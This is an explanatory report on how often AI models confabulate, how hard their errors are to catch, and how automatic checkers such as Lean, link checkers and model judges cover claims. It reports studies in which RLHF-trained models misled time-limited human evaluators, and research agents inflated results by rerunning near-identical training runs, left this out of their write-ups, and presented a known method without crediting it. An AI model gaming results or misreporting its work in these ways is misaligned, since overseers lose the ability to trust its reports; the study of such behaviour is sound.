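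Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model once with a reward that predicted the ratings of people who had judged similar arguments, and once with a reward that predicted preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two models. They had too few ratings of programs to do the same for the programming task. A pilot had shown that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

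The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues compared this rate before and after training, using only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positive rate, before and after | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
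| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models were right about as often as before, but evaluators approved more of their work and accepted at least 50% more wrong answers. In the first row, evaluators ended up getting 58.5% of their judgements wrong, when guessing between the two answers would have got about 50% wrong.

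Evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, even though they checked no less carefully. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on programs from the trained model. Most evaluators were affected, with between 71% and 90% making more mistakes, depending on the setup.

One reading question asked what would happen if money moved towards open-access journals. The original model defended the wrong answer with a loose argument about publishers' budgets. The trained model defended the same answer with what looked like quotations, including economic benefits in billions of dollars, and the evaluator cited these statistics as a reason for agreeing. Both models tended to make up evidence, but the original model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Its arguments also sometimes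 contradicted themselves, for example by starting with one answer and ending with the other.

The trained model's programs were harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore relied on running tests, but a wrong program could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, the original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 27%. The mistake in the original model's program was easy to find because the code was clearly laid out, but the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried. These errors are bugs rather than confabulations, so the reading task is more relevant to this question than the programming task.

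The time limits greatly affect how widely the results apply. A QuALITY passage averages about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so people given three minutes could only skim. The results may describe a busy chatbot user quite well, but not a reviewer who reads the whole document. The models were also small and are now very old, and the programming reward was based on the weakest kind of check a real developer might use.

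When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The damage therefore came from the gap between what raters approved and what was true. But the training and test tasks were of the same kinds and all had answer keys, so this comparison doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to claims that nobody can grade.

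### No safe range of easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, gives reasons to doubt that users can catch a chatbot's errors by checking only its answers to difficult questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, and BigScience's BLOOM. The models varied in size, and some had extra training to follow instructions, including RLHF.

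The questions ranged from simple addition to science. People judged how difficult the questions were and tried to tell whether models' answers were right. Zhou and colleagues then compared the models on whether errors became more common on questions people found hard, how often each model avoided answering, and how much its answers depended on the wording.

The models generally did better on questions that people found easy. But even the larger, more heavily trained models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, and people didn't reliably catch those mistakes at any level. According to IBM's *Large(r) language models*, the practical danger is that users expect a stronger model's errors to follow a pattern they understand and adjust their questions accordingly.

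Early models often avoided a question, while larger, more heavily trained ones more often gave a wrong answer that looked sensible. People often missed these errors on difficult questions. According to OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense*, the bigger models were more accurate overall, but wrong answers made up a larger share of their responses that weren't accurate. That share is close to what AA-Omniscience later called the hallucination rate.

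How often a model declines to answer also affects how much the user has to check. In an invented example, an older model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 40, while a newer one answers 60 correctly and 35 wrongly, and declines 5. The newer model is more useful to someone who can check everything, but its user has 95 answers to check instead of 60, and a slightly larger share of them are wrong.

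Rewording a question affected the newer models less, although some questions at every level of difficulty remained sensitive to wording. A user who asks twice and gets the same answer may take that as confirmation, so greater consistency doesn't always help users find errors.

According to AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concluded that user supervision could not solve the problem because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong answers. This is a fair warning about the models and people in the study, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because the same people could check answers much better if they had, for example, a link to the exact source passage.

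Zhou and colleagues also published dozens of hand-picked examples of similar problems in models that came out too late for the paper, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but these can't show how common the problems were. Models had also become less likely to avoid answering, but that trend has turned out to be reversible, as Gemini 4 Argon's abstentions on AA-Omniscience show.

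### Research that only specialists can judge

In the 2024 experiments, someone else already knew the right answer, but new research has no known answer to check against, and a reader may need the raw data as well as expertise to judge it. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether AI agents could invent a useful method for training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results.

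Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised chips, without internet access, and asked them to beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a strong existing method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published the method, and neither model had seen it.

Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared results after similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure dropped to 15%.

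Both agents had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, a single run will on average show no gain, but the best of ten will on average look about 1.5 points better. Both agents recognised this effect in their working notes. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out.

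The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, even though the mechanisms had little effect, and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. They do not settle how far the agents' behaviour reflected cheating, confusion or incoherence.

The researchers found all this because they had the agents' notes, the training results and the human paper. Someone with only the write-up could have checked every description of the mechanism against the code and still misjudged how well it worked. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes part of the reason for using an agent.

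Newer models did better but left similar gaps. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, got the highest score by building on a partial copy of the published method. It didn't name the method or say that its work came from an existing technique. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score.

Researchers can also have people who already know the answer grade the work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two such case studies. Agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors judged the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. Few overseers could be better prepared than someone who has just finished studying the same question, but this method only works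 when a person has already done the research.

### False claims and poor judgement

Epoch AI's other test uses work that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

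*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November, none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of general capability. People graded the work.

Models can lose marks in Epoch AI's two tests for faults other than confabulation, so a score of 65% does not mean a confabulation rate of 35%. Fable 5.1 lost marks for a chart that crammed in too much information, which is a design fault anyone can see, not a false claim. Other faults mislead the reader without an invented fact.

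| Fault | Example | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Invented statistics about open-access journals | Look for them in the passage |
| Misleading omission | Repeated training runs missing from the write-up | Read the agent's notes or logs |
| Poor judgement | A flaw in an experiment's setup presented as a discovery | Examine the setup and question the interpretation |
| Poor presentation | An overcrowded chart | Look at the chart |

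In the third example, from a pilot experiment in October, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' responses that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Checking the 22% figure against the data would have confirmed it.

On a broad definition, Astra's conclusion is also a confabulation. But Astra reached it by misinterpreting real results, and more factual knowledge probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake. The right response was to recognize that the experiment was faulty and rerun it with a higher limit, rather than decline to answer.

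In the November round, models doing research tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These tests don't show that omissions and bad judgement have replaced confabulation. Neither test counted false statements separately, and there are few earlier results to compare them with because models have only recently become good enough to attempt such work. In an earlier trial at Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed every task drawn from Ho's own job. Some of these faults are therefore new because models couldn't previously do the work in which they occur. For example, a model has to be able to run an experiment before it can misinterpret the results.

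### Checking less as models improve

People can catch an error only if they look for it. Most of the invented references in the bioRxiv preprints that Zhao, Wang and colleagues followed survived into journals, although a search for the title could have exposed many of them. Reviewers evidently could have found those errors by checking, without better tools or more expertise.

Better models give people less reason to check their work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Checking less is reasonable for a simple chart, but when a claim takes an hour to check, people are more tempted to stop checking and a mistake is less likely to be obvious.

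If a checker finds every error in the outputs they examine,

Undetected error rate = error rate × (1 − share of outputs checked).

Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of its outputs and its user checks 90% of them. Mistakes then get through in 1% of all outputs. If a better model makes mistakes in only 2% of its outputs, but the user feels reassured and checks only 40%, the figure rises to 1.2%. To keep it at 1%, the user would still have to check half of the better model's outputs.

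## How much can automatic checking cover?

Software can now check long mathematical proofs, run a model's code and test within seconds whether a cited web page exists. Each of these checks covers less than a user wants to know. A proof can be valid but prove the wrong theorem, and a real page may not support the claim that cites it. For most other claims, the automatic checkers are language models, which can miss the same errors as the model they check. Nobody seems to have measured whether software can check a rising or falling share of models' claims.

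### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof as code. Lean's kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already checked. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. New proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library with more than 270,000 theorems, according to a June presentation by Lean (2026).

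On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, about 372 open problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript's argument and that two others depended on the same construction. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean. A faithful Lean version of the manuscript with the sign error would have failed at that error. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer add in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

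One of the manuscripts is the clearest example of a claim that is very hard for people to check but easy to check with software. It proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, and few people could referee it. But Leech and colleagues point out that the theorem takes only nine lines to state in Lean and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. Someone who understands those lines and runs the code can confirm the result without following the proof.

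Writing the formal version used to be the laborious part of checking a proof. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers, so checking in mathematics could catch up with writing. In October it still lagged, as more than half of OpenAI's manuscripts came without code, though OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal proofs over time.

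### Is it the right theorem?

Lean certifies the theorem in the code, which may not be the one its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but allows zero, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero makes it false. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

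The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it makes a theorem too easy to prove. If the code required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no *n* would qualify and the theorem would be trivially true. Lean would accept the proof, but it would have no bearing on whether Fermat's theorem is true.

A formal proof can also cover only part of a paper. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture had been checked, just as a real citation can make a claim it doesn't support seem more credible.

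Comparing the formal statement with the intended one can take much longer than reading nine lines. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The essential definitions take about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a mistake in one would probably have made the theorem false.

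Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blog's author could compile it only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false proof through. As of November, nobody had done all the necessary checks for many of OpenAI's papers, though the blog's author had no reason to expect the papers to fail.

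### Errors that pass the checker

When a model can keep trying until its code compiles, it gets more translations right but also leaves more errors that the compiler can't detect. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked GPT-5.2 to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. Two models then judged whether each translation that compiled had the same meaning as the original.

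| GPT-5.2's translations of 227 statements | Compiled | Judged faithful | Compiled but judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without error messages from Lean | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| With error messages from Lean | 203 | 127 | 76 |

Feedback from Lean nearly tripled the number of faithful translations. But the share of compiling translations that the judges rejected rose from 17% to 37%, so compilation became weaker evidence that a translation was right. One faulty translation, from a version of the system with more tools, was the claim that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the claim fails for the set containing only the zero matrix.

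Newer models leave far fewer of these errors, which the compiler doesn't catch. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced code that compiled on the first attempt for 94% and 96% of the statements. GPT-5.2, which judged the translations, rejected 54 of them, but a closer review found real errors in only four. The two models may have seen the textbooks in training, Opus 5.5 did part of the review, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted.

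Tools that compare a formal statement with its source still depend on language models. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), ordinary software finds Lean statements that might match a theorem in a paper, and a language model then compares their meanings. In *Fyan* (2026), an automatic audit of 300 formal statements missed 46 mismatches, although its strict standard allowed only differences that a reader would see at a glance.

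### Running the code

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. If a model writes a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, the program passes tests for 2023 and 2024 but gives the wrong answer for 2100. Unlike a formal proof, which covers every input, tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. This is how the wrong programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

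Looking up a package in its registry is a simpler check, and it exposes an invented name unless an attacker has registered it. Neither tests nor registry lookups check what the model writes about the code. A model might claim that its program is the fastest possible or complies with a privacy law, and the program would run the same way if the claim were false.

### Does the cited page exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,300 links from ten systems that search the web. Their software requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A saved copy suggests that the page once existed but has since disappeared. They classed a link as hallucinated if the request failed and they found no saved copy.

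| System (all with search) | Links | Did not open | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
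| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

These systems are now old, and the samples for four of the OpenAI models are small. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds, but the rates could be too high, because a link to a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

On a larger set of expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a failure rate of 4.2%, and two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rates of 8.5% and 9.4%. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in health and medicine.

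Rao and colleagues then gave these three models an 83-line link checker and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 (a factor of about 26), from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini (about 79) and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude (about 6).

The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated requests or charged for access. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that rate is typical, another 1% to 2% of each model's links are dead, which is more than the checker found.

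Using the checker well also takes some ability. The much smaller GPT-5-nano called the checker but kept proposing links the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were bad. More capable models may therefore gain more from the same tool.

The checker tests only whether a page exists. A model could pass by replacing a dead link with any working page on roughly the same subject, even if that page didn't support the claim. Some invented links could therefore become grounding failures, which take longer to find.

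### Checking an answer claim by claim

A checker has to read the evidence to find unsupported claims. An early example is the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024. It uses a language model to split a long answer into single claims, rewrite each one to make sense on its own, search Google for evidence and decide whether the results support the claim. Some later systems, such as the one Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard, also read the full text of cited works.

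*HalluScan* (2026) describes a common way to score such a check:

Faithfulness = supported claims / all claims.

The score treats all claims as equally important, so an answer with 19 correct background facts and one wrong drug dose scores 95%. The judge in HalluScan relies on the context it receives and on its own knowledge. If the context doesn't mention an obscure fact, the judge has only its own knowledge to use, which may have the same gap as that of the model that wrote the answer.

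### Judges that make the same mistakes

Model judges are reliable when they have an answer key. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model judge agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of answers to factual questions. Judging open-ended answers is harder. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added more and more factual errors to correct answers and found that model judges generally tracked the errors less well than other automatic methods did. One of those judges had only 4 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the best current models.

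Judges can also do well on specialised material. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if it compiled and both judges gave it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 91.5% of a random sample of another system's translations, about as often as pairs of reviewers agreed with each other (76% to 91%).

A judge becomes less useful, however, when the models it grades improve and it does not. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of right outputs that it rejects. Zhang and colleagues give this formula for the share of rejections that are real errors:

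*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*).

The table applies it to 1,000 outputs, with *m* and *f* both at 10%.

| | Author wrong 30% of the time | Author wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Right outputs rejected | 70 | 99 |
| Real errors among rejections | 79% | 8% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 | 1 |

With the better author, nearly all of the judge's warnings are false alarms, and people who check them may learn to ignore them. The number of wrong outputs that get through still falls from 30 to 1, but only if the judge keeps catching 90% of errors. It would catch a smaller share if the errors a better author still makes are the ones models rate as most plausible, which may be the case.

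Developers often use several judges, hoping one will catch what another misses, but this works less well if they all miss the same errors. Zhou and Lin (2026) tested this in *JuryProbe* with three small models from different companies. They took true claims based on Wikipedia and altered a number or swapped a name for a plausible alternative, then asked each model whether the claim was true.

All three judge models accepted the same altered number 3.1 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent, and the same swapped name 18.1 times as often. If each judge independently missed 10% of false claims, all three would miss the same claim in 1 of every 1,000 cases. An 18-fold increase would raise that to about 18 in 1,000.

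When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trusted reference for each claim, the judges never unanimously accepted a false claim. Evidence chosen by an ordinary search method also helped, but the judges then rejected more of the true claims. Access to good evidence may therefore matter more than the number of judges, and nobody can supply such evidence for claims without a written source.

Better judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. By a standard formula for correlated measurements, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

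A judge may also share mistakes with the model that wrote the claim, since the two are often trained on similar text with similar methods. Zhou and Lin made their false claims by altering true ones, but other models may accept a model's own confabulation more readily, because it was a likely output for at least one model. Letting a model check its own work is risky because models tend to favour their own output, a tendency that Queen and Zou found had grown stronger.

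### Measuring a model's doubt

Some detectors need no evidence from outside the model. One is semantic entropy, the measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. The detector groups answers with the same meaning and calculates

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If ten answers all give the same date, *H* is 0, even if the wording differs. If they split evenly between two dates, *H* is about 0.69, and if they give ten different dates, it is about 2.3. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would score about 1.1, which is as high as three answers can score.

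A high score doesn't always mean that the model is guessing. If someone asks for a novel by Charles Dickens, a model may name a different one each time and always be right. An ambiguous question can also raise the score.

A low score can also mislead, because a model's samples can agree on a wrong answer. A model that has learned a popular myth, or a figure that was correct last year, may repeat it every time. Chakrabarti found that the signal also weakens after a first error, so it is less useful in long answers. Semantic entropy therefore works best for arbitrary facts that a model has not learned, such as obscure birthdays, and these are often easy to look up.

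### Claims that no tool covers

Sometimes the only reason software can't check a claim is that it lacks access to private records. More access would let it check more claims, though privacy rules limit how much it can be given. If a claim is about an event that nobody recorded, the software can at most report that it found no source, which doesn't show whether the claim is true.

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but usually only after someone has acted on them. Until then, software can check only whether they are consistent. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing, at least one figure is wrong. But software would accept 70% and 30%, however poor the forecast. Even the outcome is little evidence of whether a single forecast was good, since events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten.

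A causal judgement often mixes claims that software can check with one that it can't. For the failed campaign, a tool could confirm the launch dates and sales figures, but not that the late launch caused the failure. Lean could verify a statistical theorem used in the analysis, but not that the theorem's assumptions hold for this market.

Models that work as agents also describe their own work, and software can check some of these descriptions against a log. If an agent says it ran all the tests, the log should show them. Claims about why it chose a method are harder to check, since a model may describe reasoning it never did, as Claude did with the cosine. The agents' write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment misled mainly by leaving things out, so a tool that checks each claim separately could approve every sentence of a misleading report.

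## What have forecasters predicted, and what do the trends support?

People who predicted in 2023 that confabulation would largely disappear by 2025 were wrong about the timing, though error rates have since fallen substantially. Sceptics were right that it would continue but seldom said how common it would be. If current trends hold, errors in easy-to-check claims will keep getting rarer. The number of errors in hard-to-check claims could still grow if people ask models for many more such claims.

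### Forecasts that the problem would soon end

IEEE Spectrum's *Hallucinations could blunt ChatGPT's success* (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was confident in March 2023 that hallucination would disappear as models learned to anchor their answers in reality. According to Turing Post's summary of the article, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that human feedback alone would not be enough. Sutskever gave no deadline, so nobody can score his forecast yet, but other forecasters were more specific.

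In June 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in Delhi that in "a year and a half, two years" hallucination would be in "a much, much better place" and people would no longer be talking about it (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will…*). The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, offered to bet $25,000 against Suleyman's prediction, then reported that Suleyman's definition of success allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

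Gordon Crovitz, who co-runs the news-rating company NewsGuard, predicted that models would "begin to stop confabulating" in 2024. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn founder who was then on Microsoft's board, told *Time* in September 2023 that hallucinations could fall to the rate of human experts "within months" (quoted by Marcus).

| Forecaster | Deadline | What would count as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
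| Altman | December 2024 to June 2025 | Much less hallucination, and people no longer discuss it | Missed |
| Suleyman | 2025 | At most 20% of answers wrong, by Marcus's account | Depends on the test |
| Hoffman | Some time in 2024 | As few errors as human experts | Missed |
| Crovitz | 2024 | Any clear decline | Probably met |

Altman's deadline passed in June 2025. That month, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) listed a US health department report that cited nonexistent studies and a *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list that attributed invented books to real authors. A forum post by highplainsdem (2026) quotes an April 2025 TechCrunch article reporting that o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model, hallucinated on 33% of questions in PersonQA, the company's own test of facts about people. Tim Sanders, a business school fellow interviewed by Axios, expected reasoning models to err more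 because they make more attempts at each problem.

Suleyman's forecast is harder to score. The 33% on PersonQA and the 31% of AA-Omniscience questions that Claude 4.1 Opus answered wrongly in November 2025 are both above the 20% limit. With search, however, GPT-5 answered about 95% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Marcus and Suleyman could each have claimed the $25,000, because the reported terms did not name a test or say whether the model could use search. Suleyman was wrong by the ordinary meaning of "largely eliminated", which is much stricter than 20%.

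Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, at one point gave a yes answer to *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* an 8% chance. They also had to guess what would count as fixed, since the market's rules set no error rate for it.

Hoffman didn't say how often human experts are wrong, but in the 2024 Stanford study, specialist legal research tools hallucinated on up to a third of questions, and most clients would not accept a lawyer who invented or misread the law that often.

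The optimists' best argument, made by Crovitz, was that AI companies sell to businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy information, whereas social media companies can profit from falsehoods that hold people's attention. Sanders saw the incentive differently: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." Both pressures seem real. Google's Gemini 4 models now decline many questions they can't answer, while some equally capable competitors still guess.

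Habib, an AI entrepreneur and former Google researcher, argued in Fortune (2024) that models can be useful before anyone solves hallucination, as "conjecture machines" that propose strange ideas for someone to filter. This has worked well in mathematics, where the program Lean can reject a bad proof, but no comparable filter exists for business advice.

### Forecasts that it would persist

Marcus predicted that 2024 would bring no robust solution to hallucinations, and predicted the same for 2025 with high confidence. He wrote in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that hallucinations "will continue to haunt generative AI". They did, but a few well-publicised mistakes would have made this prediction true even if error rates had fallen by 90%. Marcus had already accepted in late 2024 that hallucinations "may have declined".

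LeCun went further, arguing in September 2025 that models which write one token at a time "cannot be made factual", according to PPC Land. LeCun's best-known argument for this concerns the way errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, then

Chance that an answer of *T* tokens stays right = (1 − *e*)^*T*.

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct and a 10,000-token answer has almost none. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one.

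Both assumptions fail in practice. In Chakrabarti's data, errors cluster, and the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim after an unsupported one was still supported half the time. Outside checks make recovery much easier. If each line of Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and nobody could fix errors, the proof would have about a 1 in 440,000 chance of being right. But Lean reports faulty steps, so the author can repair them. LeCun's argument therefore has more force for long reports that nobody can check this way.

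The linguist Emily Bender made the most direct forecast of where errors will end up. She told O'Brien in 2023 that confabulation was unfixable and that, even if developers could make models right more often, the remaining failures would probably be harder for readers to notice "because they are more obscure".

The results for research citations support Bender's forecast, since search removed most bad references but was less effective against claims cited to real sources that didn't support them. Invented package names count against it, because they have persisted even though anyone can look them up. Bender gave no date or measure, so the forecast is a partial success at best.

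Bender also said that when a model's text is correct, "that is by chance". This is hard to reconcile with models that now decline to answer most of the questions they would get wrong.

### Do models confabulate less than people?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he suspected that AI models "hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", though he added that it depends on the measure (BusinessGhana, *AI models hallucinate less than humans*). According to Business Today (2025), he defined hallucination as confidently saying something wrong and cited tests in which Claude beat people on factual quizzes.

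A quiz favours a model, which has read far more than any contestant. At work, a person who doesn't know a date usually looks it up or asks a colleague. A fairer test would give people and models the same tools, let both decline to answer, and count only the errors they state with confidence. The remark about surprise may matter more, because people decide what to check partly by guessing where mistakes are likely. An error in an unexpected place is therefore more likely to get through, even if such errors are rare.

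### Forecasts made in 2026

On 31 August 2026 Elon Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) notes that Musk had made a similar forecast for the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against the new one. Taken literally, the forecast would require models to confabulate less than careful professionals in every kind of desk work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models and none met its standard for employees on any task, so models would have to improve a great deal in the remaining 13 months.

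Marcus still lists "not make stuff up" among the things that people can usually do and machines struggle with. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he allows that reliability may be improving but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the money invested. This prediction is about financial returns, so it could come true even if confabulation became rare.

Marcus has also predicted that pure language models will still hallucinate in 2029, though other architectures may do better, as worded in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. This is very likely to be right if a single confident error counts. It may also be hard to judge, since most leading chatbots can already search the web and run code, and people could disagree about whether such a system is a pure language model.

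A more informative forecast would specify a fixed set of questions, the tools allowed, an error rate and a date. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the current version of AA-Omniscience, answers 22% of the questions wrongly. A forecaster could predict, for example, that the most accurate model at the end of 2028 will answer fewer than 10% of the same questions wrongly. That would require the share of wrong answers to fall by about a third each year.

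### Are people giving models harder work?

The limited public data don't show a clear move towards using AI for harder work. Anthropic (2026) analysed a million Claude conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 and compared the results with data from the previous November. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* summarises the change as Claude's use "spreading out but getting simpler".

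This counts against the idea that better models automatically attract harder questions. But if many newcomers arrive with simple questions, the average task can become simpler even while experienced users bring more hard work than before. The February data also predate Claude Fable 5 and the other models that now do longer jobs.

In the January edition of the same research, based on the November data, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that require a college degree and 70% of those that require less than a high school education. The length of the task seems to matter more than the education required, since success fell as the time a person would need increased. Long tasks also tend to take longer to check.

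Experience may partly offset this. PPC Land reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after adjusting for task, model and country.

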